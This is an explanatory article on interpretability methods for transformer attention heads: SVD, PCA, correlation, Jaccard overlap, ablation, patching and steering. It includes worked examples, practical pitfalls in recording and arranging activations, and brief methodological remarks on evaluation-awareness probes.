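# Finding structure and redundancy across attention heads with SVD, PCA, correlation and Jaccard overlap

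## What attention heads do and what the four methods measure

An attention head is one of the small parallel units inside a transformer, the neural-network architecture behind most large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and attention heads move information between token positions. GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model that researchers still train and study, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Larger models have hundreds or thousands. No one designs each head for a particular function. Its weights are set by training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it does.

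Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what attention heads do. Inspecting heads one at a time is slow, and many of them appear to do overlapping work, so researchers also use standard tools from linear algebra and statistics. Singular value decomposition (SVD) and principal component analysis (PCA) break a large table of numbers into a few patterns. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, and Jaccard overlap measures how much two lists have in common. All four methods describe a model without changing it. To learn whether a head matters for some behaviour, researchers also have to alter the head and see whether the behaviour changes.

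### One token through an attention layer

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an AI model from Anthropic, repeats a name from earlier in a text. The first sentence of their prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally, and the second breaks off after the word "Aunt", where the model continues with "Sally". To predict this at the final "Aunt", the model needs information from several tokens earlier, which only attention can bring forward.

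Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a vector for the token itself. Every attention head adds its output to this vector, and so does every MLP layer (the transformer's other main kind of layer, which works on each position separately). We write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ and $d_{\text{model}}$ for the number of entries in it. This number ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which is also the source of the notation here.

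Let $i$ be the position of the final "Aunt". A single head multiplies $x_i$ by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. Queries, keys and values are short vectors of length $d_{\text{head}}$, often 64 or 128. Each position's score is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. A softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the attention weights $A_{ij}$.

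In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that mattered attended from the final "Aunt" to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues traced the attention scores to two matches between query and key, one with names in general and one with names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already copied the information that Sally is an aunt from the first "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", since the name alone doesn't indicate it. A head therefore reads whatever information has accumulated at a position, which can include much more than the token itself.

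The attention weights then mix the values into one vector, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, which is the head's output *before* the output projection. Multiplying this vector by the matrix $W_O$ gives $h(x)_i = W_O r_i$, which has the same dimension as the residual stream. This is the head's output *after* the output projection, or its write to the residual stream. The layer adds the writes of all its heads to $x_i$. Papers use "head output" for both vectors, which differ in dimension and coordinates, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.

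Putting the steps together gives the whole head in two formulas:

$$h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $W_{OV}=W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix and $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is the QK matrix. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable. Freezing the attention weights at their values on some prompt makes the head's output a linear function of its input, which is a large part of why linear-algebra tools are useful here.

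Both matrices are large but have low rank. The toy models in that work typically have 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, which gives a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each OV matrix therefore has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000, but its rank is at most 64 because the head's output is computed from a 64-dimensional vector. This means the matrix can read from at most 64 independent directions and write to at most 64.

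Elhage and colleagues also show that the usual textbook operation, stacking the results of a layer's heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, is equivalent to adding up a separate write from each head. A researcher can therefore record, delete or swap one head's write without changing those of the other heads in the layer.

The formulas above use column vectors, whereas some papers, including the interpretability survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), use row vectors. The OV product then appears as $W_V W_O$, the transpose of the matrix above, so decomposing it gives the input and output directions in swapped positions. The formulas also leave out biases, normalisation and rotary position embeddings, which are a common way to encode word order. Rotary embeddings alter the query and key projections according to position, as Kamath and colleagues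 point out, so in models that use them a single fixed QK matrix does not fully determine the attention scores.

### What each method takes in

SVD takes one matrix $M$, of any shape, and writes it as

$$M=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

SVD splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction $v_k$, an output direction $u_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For an OV matrix, the part with the largest $\sigma_k$ shows which direction of the residual stream the head amplifies most ($v_k$) and which direction it maps that input to ($u_k$). This calculation uses only the weights, so it doesn't require a prompt.

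PCA takes a data matrix. Each row is one observation, say one head's write at one token position, and each column is one coordinate. After subtracting each column's mean to get a centred matrix $\tilde X$ with $n$ rows, PCA solves

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X = V\Lambda V^{\top}.$$

PCA finds perpendicular directions (the columns of $V$), ordered by how much the data vary along them (the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$). An SVD of the centred data $\tilde X$ gives the same directions, with variances $\sigma_k^2/(n-1)$, so PCA is SVD plus centring. If a head always adds roughly the same large vector, that vector will dominate an SVD of the uncentred data, while PCA will show what changes from token to token.

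Pearson correlation takes two series of equal length, $a$ and $b$, whose entries come in pairs:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}.$$

The result, between −1 and 1, measures how closely the two series rise and fall together along a straight line. For example, the series might be the sizes of two heads' writes on the same thousand prompts. If the second head's write is always twice the size of the first's, $r$ is 1. The formula takes one number per prompt from each head, so the researcher has to choose how to reduce each vector to a single number.

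Jaccard overlap takes two sets:

$$J(S,T)=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}.$$

The Jaccard index is the share of all members of either set that belong to both. In a typical use, *Translation Heads* (2026) ranks heads by their effect in two kinds of experiment on machine translation. It compares the top 5% of "language heads" with the top 5% of "translation heads" and finds indices typically below 0.2 across models from the Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2 families. The index can make the overlap look smaller than it is, since two equally long lists with an index of 0.2 share a third of their members. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to neurons instead of heads, using the top 0.1% for each pair of tasks.

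Jaccard overlap and correlation can both be computed from a table of importance scores. The Jaccard index depends only on which heads are selected, while rank correlations use the order of every head compared, including the many unimportant ones. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports the Jaccard index and two rank correlations for the same types of heads.

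### Three meanings of "redundant"

People who study heads often end up calling some of them redundant, and the word covers at least three different findings.

Redundancy can mean that two heads have similar activations. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared the attention weights of heads within the same layer of small GPT-style models, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way). They describe heads in early and late layers as the most redundant and heads in middle layers as the most distinct. This comparison covers only where heads attend, and two heads that attend to the same tokens can still write quite different outputs because their OV matrices differ.

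Redundancy can also mean that one head is predictable from others. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) fits linear regressions that reconstruct one head's queries, keys or values from those of other heads. For keys in Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, five well-chosen heads give a mean $R^2$ of 0.76 on web text, so the regressions explain about three quarters of the variance. Predictability is a weaker condition than similarity. If one head's keys are a rotated copy of another's, a linear map recovers them perfectly, even though the cosine similarity between the two vectors might be zero. Because the regressions reconstruct only queries, keys or values, they do not by themselves establish that a head's output can be reconstructed.

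Finally, "redundant" can mean that the model works without the head. Early pruning studies, which deleted many heads with little loss in performance, used this sense. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* why it can mislead. If heads A and B do the same job, deleting either one barely affects the model, but deleting both seriously damages it.

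None of the three findings guarantees the others. When two heads make identical writes, the writes add up, so removing one head halves their joint contribution, and the model may well need the full amount. A head can also be unlike any other in the model and still be dispensable, because the task doesn't use it. *HydraHead* (2026) argues that heads within a layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, are "not redundant copies", since their writes favour many different next tokens. It also lists layers that include both heads critical for long texts and heads it classes as replaceable. These findings are compatible because "redundant" can mean either that a head duplicates another or that the model can do without it.

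A component may be dispensable for one task but not for another. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), a study of layers and neurons in the older models BERT and XLNet, distinguished general redundancy from redundancy relative to a particular task.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative: zeros (zero ablation), the component's average over some dataset (mean ablation), or its value from a different input (resample ablation). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. A head that adds the same vector on every prompt can therefore look important under zero ablation but will appear to do nothing under mean ablation.

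Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one head's output with the saved one, and checks how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and state a location, so a shift points to components that handle the landmark. To look for components that handle the language, the researcher could instead patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

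The direction of copying matters too. Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the "clean" one, whose behaviour needs explaining. Copying Louvre activations into its run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether a component is necessary for the answer "Rome". Copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run, denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. When either of two heads can do the job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who stops there will miss both. Denoising finds each of them. (The terms overlap: noising with a second prompt and resample ablation are the same operation.)

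Steering changes activations during a run in order to change behaviour, with the model's weights left as they are. In its standard form, which *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) sets out, one adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream at some layer, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i+\alpha v.$$

A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations on examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average on examples that do not. The later layers then process the shifted vector, so the same $v$ can have different effects in different contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. Steering can also mean scaling a head's output or setting it to zero. Setting it to zero is mechanically the same as ablation, but Zhang and colleagues call it ablation when the aim is to diagnose what a component does, and steering when the aim is to change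 the output using a component already located.

### Which method for which question

Investigations usually need several of these tools. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for browsing heads, describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the pieces of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. On other text, the same head joins the pieces of long words or attends from one line break to an earlier one. Attention weights on varied text revealed these three behaviours, and PCA of the head's activations separated them into clusters. But only a sweep through the years showed that the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 and then stops.

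Choosing what to change also requires interventions. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) ranks heads by zeroing their outputs and measuring the change in the probability of the right answer. It uses SVD only to examine what information the important heads contain.

| Question | Method to start with | What it takes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this head respond to? | Attention weights on varied text, then SVD of the head's weights or PCA of its activations | Prompts; the QK and OV matrices; a centred data matrix | The tokens the head links, and the main directions it reads and writes |
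| How many independent patterns are there? | PCA | A centred data matrix | Directions in order of variance, uncorrelated with one another (a weaker property than full independence) |
| Which heads vary together? | Pearson correlation | Two series from the same prompts | A number from −1 to 1 for each pair of heads |
| Do two tasks use the same heads? | Jaccard overlap | Two sets of important heads, one per task | A number from 0 to 1 |
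| What should be changed? | Ablation or patching to find candidates, then steering to try the change | A running model, chosen prompts and a measure of the behaviour | The change in the model's output |

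## Recording activations and arranging them in matrices

SVD, PCA and correlation all take a matrix of numbers as input. A model produces far more internal values than anyone wants to keep, so the researcher chooses which ones to save, at which tokens and on which prompts. The researcher then chooses how to arrange the saved record, called an activation trace, into rows and columns. Each of these choices can change what the analysis finds.

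### What to record

The simplest thing to save is the attention pattern, the weights $A_{ij}$. It is easy to read because each weight links two known tokens, but it shows only where a head attends. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) studied BERT, which has 12 heads in each of 12 layers. Nearly all heads in the last layers had similar patterns, with attention concentrated on full stops and commas, but their outputs were less alike. Judging by dot products between a head's output vectors at different tokens, some heads mostly linked repetitions of the same word, while others linked different words. Adding up attention patterns over many texts didn't help, because it left little more than a diagonal, meaning that tokens attend to themselves and their neighbours.

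Queries, keys and values hold more detail, and the choice among them matters because the same heads can look redundant in their keys but distinct in their values. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* tracked the weights of OLMo-2, an open model, through training and measured how much the heads in a layer draw on the same input directions. The overlap grew fastest for keys, grew more slowly for queries, and stayed close to zero for values.

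In many recent models, heads also share keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Some software copies the shared vectors so that each head appears to have its own set. A researcher who compares the copies will find groups of four heads with identical keys and values in every layer, simply because of how the model is built. It is safer to count each shared key or value once. Each head still has its own queries, attention pattern and output.

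A head's output can be recorded either before the output projection $W_O$ or after it, as the vector the head adds to the residual stream. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took the vectors before $W_O$ and concatenated them across all heads in a layer. They used the result to train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Concatenating the heads let them find directions spread over several heads. Because each head kept its own block of coordinates, they could also measure how much each head contributed to a direction.

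However, coordinate 5 of one head is unrelated to coordinate 5 of another before $W_O$ is applied. After $W_O$, all heads write in the coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher can compare their writes directly. Luger and colleagues save an even smaller piece, $A_{ij}W_{OV}x_j$, the part of a head's write that comes from one attended token. They leave out the values because these differ from that piece only by the attention weight and the fixed matrix $W_O$, and they consider the PCA qualitatively the same. The details can still differ because $W_O$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a direction that dominates before $W_O$ may barely reach the residual stream.

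The last option is a single number per head and prompt, such as how much zeroing the head affects the right answer, which *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* uses to rank heads. This scalar effect measures behaviour directly and is easy to compare across heads, but it takes more compute to collect. One run of GPT-2 small yields the vectors of all 144 heads, while measuring their scalar effects on the same prompt takes 144 further runs. Two heads with equal effects may also write completely different vectors.

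### Which tokens and which prompts

A 200-token prompt gives 200 output vectors for every head. Many researchers keep only the last token's vector, because every prompt has a last token and the model can draw on the whole text there. But some heads contribute mostly at other positions. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tested this by zeroing a head and then restoring its original activations at some positions only. For one head in Qwen2.5-7B that matters for arithmetic, restoring activations at the answer tokens repaired all of the damage, while restoring them at the prompt tokens repaired 2%. For another head, which matters for clock-time questions, the prompt tokens accounted for 82% of the repair and the answer tokens for 6% when each was restored separately. Recording only prompt tokens would miss most of what the arithmetic head contributes.

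Mixing positions creates a different problem because position then becomes a source of variation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids this by fitting a separate PCA for every combination of layer, component and position, which leaves only one row per prompt in each matrix. *ICLR* (2025), a paper on representations that models form from their context, takes a window of 50 tokens and averages the activations for each distinct token before running PCA. Averaging removes the differences between occurrences of a token, so it is suitable only when those differences are not being studied. Luger and colleagues instead keep the token pairs on which a head's output is largest. This selection shows what the head does when it is active, but not how often it is inactive.

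The prompts can come from a broad corpus, from one task or from contrasting pairs. A broad corpus shows what a head usually does. Luger and colleagues looked at a head that earlier work had found by studying multiple-choice questions, and none of its strongest examples in general text was a multiple-choice question. Their best guess is that the head does something more general, picking out which earlier item will come up next in the text. But a behaviour that is rare in the corpus will hardly affect a PCA of it. Prompts from one task give many observations of that behaviour, though the result is not necessarily a full description of the head.

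Contrasting pairs are used to isolate one distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs in which the same task appears once as an ordinary user's request and once as a test. The two versions match in style, length and topic, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel most of what they share. The difference gives a direction for the chosen contrast, but it can't show how many other patterns a head has.

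### From a record to a matrix

A full record of head outputs has five indices: layer, head, prompt, token position and dimension. For GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts, with one position per prompt, the outputs before $W_O$ come to 144 × 1,000 × 64 numbers, or about 9.2 million. PCA works on a matrix, which has only two indices, so the researcher has to flatten the record in one of several ways.

| Rows | Columns | Size | Question |
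|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One head's output before $W_O$ | 1,000 × 64 | In which directions does this head's output vary? |
| Prompts | All heads' outputs before $W_O$, end to end | 1,000 × 9,216 | Which patterns involve several heads at once? |
| Every head on every prompt | The write after $W_O$ | 144,000 × 768 | Which directions of the residual stream do heads share? |
| Prompts | One scalar effect per head | 1,000 × 144 | Which heads matter on the same prompts? |
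| Heads | One scalar effect per prompt | 144 × 1,000 | How do heads differ from one another across prompts? |

Each head has its own average write, so if a researcher stacks the writes of all heads without first subtracting these averages, the leading components may simply separate one head from another. Placing the heads end to end avoids this but produces a matrix with more than nine times as many columns as rows. The table of scalar effects is much smaller. *Structural Inference* (2025), which studies a small language model, computes one number for each head and token and runs PCA across the heads of each layer.

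### Centring and scaling

PCA software centres each column, so the layout of the matrix determines what centring removes. If the rows are prompts and the columns are heads, centring removes each head's average effect and leaves how its effect on each prompt differs from that average. If the matrix is transposed, centring removes each prompt's average over heads instead. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that centring the columns and centring the rows generally give different counts of dimensions for the same data.

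Sometimes the right mean to subtract is the mean of a group. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from a country to a city outside that country. From the head's query vector for each country, they subtracted the average over all countries, which removed what the queries share merely because they are all about countries. They did the same with the keys of cities. After the subtraction, each country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (mean cosine similarity −0.47) and was unrelated to the keys of other cities (+0.01).

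When a matrix combines activations from two groups of prompts, the difference between the groups can dominate the first principal component. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) pools questions that call for reasoning with questions that call for recall, and the first component captures most of the difference between the two group means. This is useful for studying that difference, but a researcher who wants to study variation within the groups has to subtract each group's mean first.

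Scaling to unit variance means dividing each centred column by its standard deviation. This makes sense when columns have different units, or when a few heads with large effects would otherwise dominate the result. But it also gives a head whose effect barely changes the same weight as one that often determines the answer, and those small changes may be noise. There is usually less reason to scale the coordinates of an activation vector, since they share a unit and later layers respond to their actual sizes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* runs PCA on the raw vectors.

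### Normalisation, outliers and attention sinks

In most current models, an attention layer does not read the residual stream directly. A normalisation step first rescales the vector at each position. A common version, RMSNorm, is

$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(x)=\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

The full version also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which a researcher can absorb into the next weight matrix, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) do in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Normalisation removes the length of $x$, so attention depends mainly on its direction, as *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) notes. A study of what heads read should therefore use normalised vectors, while a study of how writes add up needs the raw stream.

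PCA results can depend heavily on where in the model the activations are recorded. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran PCA on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. The first component explained up to 93% of the variance in the middle layers, 64% after the last layer, and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it explained about 4 to 5% throughout.

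Massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, can produce this pattern. They are often thousands of times the normal size. Suppose 768 coordinates each have a variance of 1, but one token in 200 has the value 1,000 in a single coordinate. These tokens add 0.005 × 0.995 × 1,000², or about 4,975, to the variance of that coordinate, while everything else contributes 768. The first component then explains about 87% of the variance but describes only one token in 200.

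Earlier research by another team found that such tokens are almost always the first token of a text or delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. Sun and colleagues studied why. In the seven Llama and Qwen models they tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in layer 2 of 32 and last until layer 31. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces their appearance to a single layer, after which their direction remains stable. They come mainly from the MLP layers, so what attention heads write in the middle of the model should be much less affected than the residual stream.

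Recording head writes does not remove attention sinks, however. A sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. If two heads each put 90% of their attention on the first token and the remaining 10% on completely different tokens, their attention patterns have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. One remedy is to drop the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to one, while recording the first token's share separately.

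Outliers and sinks often occur together, but a model can have one without the other, so researchers have to check for each separately. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%.

### How many samples, and what to hold out

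After centring, a table with $n$ rows has at most $n-1$ independent directions. A hundred prompts in a 4,096-dimensional model can show no more than 99, however many the model uses. The estimates go wrong well before that limit. A common measure of how many directions carry most of the variance is the effective rank,

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances that PCA returns. If $D$ of them are equal and the rest are zero, $\gamma$ is $D$. Chun and colleagues show that for a sample of $P$ rows and $Q$ columns, under some simplifying assumptions, the usual estimate follows

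$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma.$$

The $1/Q$ term comes from recording only some of the neurons, as in brain research. In a language model we can record all the coordinates, so only the number of prompts matters. If the true effective rank is 100, then 100 prompts give an estimate of about 50, and 1,000 prompts give about 91. Chun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, although it still showed roughly how dimensionality rises and falls across layers. They also provide a corrected estimator.

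Having too few tokens can also make a regression look better than it is. Predicting one head's keys from those of five others in Llama-3.1 8B takes 5 × 128 = 640 input coordinates. With 500 tokens, a regression could generally fit any target perfectly, including random numbers. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* used about 30,000 tokens from 150 sequences, but tokens in one sequence are not independent samples. *Priors in Time* (2025) finds that activations are correlated along a sequence and that their dimensionality rises with position. The effective sample size is therefore between 150 and 30,000, so it is worth reporting both the number of sequences and the number of tokens.

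Repeating the analysis on new samples is one way to check whether there is enough data. *Structural Inference* repeats its analysis on 10 independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset and reports how much the components change. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives no confidence intervals and presents its plots as descriptive.

Held-out data guards against overfitting. PCA picks the directions that vary most in the sample, including directions that vary by chance, so a component will look better on the data that produced it than on new data. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception in model reasoning, fits PCA on training texts only and then projects activations onto the resulting components. The means and scales should come from the training texts too. The data should ideally be split by prompt, or by template if many prompts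 share one, because a random split of tokens puts neighbours from the same sentence in both the training and held-out sets.

### A small example with four heads

The following table contains invented data for four prompts, which is far too few for real work but few enough to calculate the SVD, correlations and overlaps by hand. Each entry is a scalar effect, the drop in the log-probability of the right answer when the head is zeroed, minus that head's average drop over the four prompts. The units are arbitrary.

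| Prompt | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| p2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| p3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| p4 | −3 | −6 | 1 | −1 |

Centring makes each column sum to zero. A negative entry means that the head helps less than it does on average, not necessarily that it harms the answer. Centring also removes the averages from the table, so the table cannot show which head matters most overall.

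### When the first component tracks the wrong thing

Bad choices in recording or arranging activations often produce a large, stable first component that follows prompt length, token position or answer format, and they rarely cause an error message. The simplest check is to compare each component with these quantities. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* computes a rank correlation between each component and the time span mentioned in the prompt. Doing the same for prompt length takes one more line of code.

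Controlling for answer format requires specially designed prompts. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* pairs prompts that have the same answer but require different computations, such as an addition and a multiplication that both give 9, and includes controls that share a format. The strongest SVD directions of some heads responded mainly to such surface features, and without the controls one could easily have mistaken them for directions that represent the operation.

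The same doubt applies to research on whether models can tell that they are being tested. Researchers often train a probe, a linear classifier on activations, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. But test prompts tend to look like benchmarks, with numbered options and fixed instructions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies format and context separately in a 2 × 2 design and finds that the probes largely track format and fail when the format changes. The matched pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* are a reasonable but incomplete answer to this problem, because the two halves of a pair still differ in wording, and the resulting direction might partly represent words like "benchmark".

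The researcher has to add the missing combinations of format and context, such as casual requests that are tests and benchmark-style questions from ordinary users, and run the decomposition again. Collecting more prompts of the same kind won't help, because format and context will still vary together.

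## Using SVD to split a head's weights into directions

Unlike recorded activations, a head's weights don't depend on which prompts a researcher chose, so decomposing the weights avoids components that track prompt length or answer format. But weights show only what a head could do. To find out what it does on a particular text, researchers use SVD to split the weights into directions, then use recorded activations to see which directions are active.

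### Splitting the QK and OV matrices

Like the OV matrix, the QK matrix has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, because queries and keys have only $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. In GPT-2 small, $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64, so an SVD of either matrix gives at most 64 non-zero singular values.

Substituting the SVD of the QK matrix into the attention score gives

$$x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}}(x_i\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

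Each term multiplies three numbers: how much of $u_k$ the query token contains, the strength $\sigma_k$, and how much of $v_k$ the key token contains. The sum is the score before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, which scales every term equally. The following invented head has four directions:

| Direction | Query · $u_k$ | Strength $\sigma_k$ | Key · $v_k$ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −1 |
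| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The score is 13, and most of it comes from the third direction. The first direction is four times as strong but contributes almost nothing, because these two tokens contain little of it.

For the OV matrix, the same substitution gives

$$W_{OV}\,x_j=\sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}}\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j)\,u_k.$$

Each pair of directions has one that the head reads from, $v_k$, and one that it writes to, $u_k$. The head adds $u_k$ to the residual stream in proportion to how much of $v_k$ the attended token contains, scaled by the attention weight.

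Researchers decompose these products instead of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ alone because the individual matrices are not unique. Rotating a head's queries and keys together changes both matrices but leaves their product, and therefore every attention score, the same.

Many models also add biases. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) handles them in GPT-2 small by appending a constant 1 to each input vector and including the biases in the matrices. The QK matrix still has rank 64, but the OV matrix has rank 65, because the output bias does not pass through the 64-number value vector.

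### Reading a direction as a list of tokens

At the end of a run, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. An OV write direction $u_k$ lies in the same space as the residual stream, so $W_U u_k$ also gives a number for every token. Researchers usually interpret a direction by listing the tokens with the highest numbers.

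Ahmad and colleagues did this for a task in which the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". They also measured how much of each read direction the head's input contained, on average, for prompts about men and for prompts about women. They use row vectors, so $u$ and $v$ swap roles in their formulas. In the table, head 9.7 means head 7 of layer 9, counting from zero.

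| Head | Strength | Top tokens | Mean reading, "he" prompts | Mean reading, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 8.87 | His, his, He | +0.115 | −0.453 |
| 10.9 | 9.15 | her, she, She | −0.273 | +0.652 |
| 11.7 | 22.07 | herself, Her, her | +0.755 | +0.774 |

The direction in head 11.7 can't help the model choose between the two pronouns, because its reading is nearly the same for men and women. Someone looking only at the weights would probably still pick it first, since it is by far the strongest direction and its tokens are plainly feminine.

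Token lists are also limited to the direct path from a head to the output, so they leave out the effect of any later layer that reads the direction and transforms it. They suit OV directions better than QK directions, which are never written to the residual stream. For QK directions, researchers usually look at which tokens in actual text have large projections.

### Arbitrary signs and rotations

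Flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves their product unchanged, so SVD software can return either version. Rerunning the analysis can therefore swap the top and bottom of a token list, and it makes sense to read both ends. A QK term is positive when both projections are positive or both are negative, so a single pair of directions can match two different kinds of token pair, one at each end.

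Equal strengths cause a more serious ambiguity. If $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=\sigma$, then for any angle $\theta$

$$\sigma\,(u_1v_1^{\top}+u_2v_2^{\top})=\sigma\,(u_1'v_1'^{\top}+u_2'v_2'^{\top}),$$

where $u_1'=\cos\theta\,u_1+\sin\theta\,u_2$, $u_2'=-\sin\theta\,u_1+\cos\theta\,u_2$, and the $v$ directions rotate in the same way. The weights then determine a plane but no particular axes within it.

Exact ties are rare in trained models, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. A small change to the weights can rotate a direction by an angle of roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between the strengths. With strengths of 5.00 and 4.99, a change of 0.01 may be enough to mix the two directions thoroughly. A token list might then look muddled because it mixes two clean directions, or look clean partly by luck. It is safer to treat such directions as one subspace and add up their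 terms, because the total hardly depends on the choice of axes.

### Rebuilding a score from real activations

To find which singular directions a head uses in a trace, a researcher projects the recorded residual-stream vectors onto those directions and calculates each term of the attention score. If a few terms account for nearly all of the score for a pair of tokens, the head is using only a small part of its available directions for that pair.

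Franco and Crovella did this for GPT-2 small in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024). They used indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in interpretability research. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". They ran 256 such prompts and examined cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token, excluding attention to the first token.

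They treated as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and counted the terms that remained. In the invented example, the two terms of −1 are noise. Adding the 3 to them would bring their sum to +1, so the 3 and the 12 remain, and the count is two of the head's four directions. In GPT-2 small, the count was usually 20 or fewer out of 64, and often 2 or 3. It was also small on ordinary text unrelated to the task.

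The number of directions varied with each head's function. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one direction. Head 8.6, which helps keep later heads from attending to the repeated name, consistently used about six. Head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the same token, used a broad set, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

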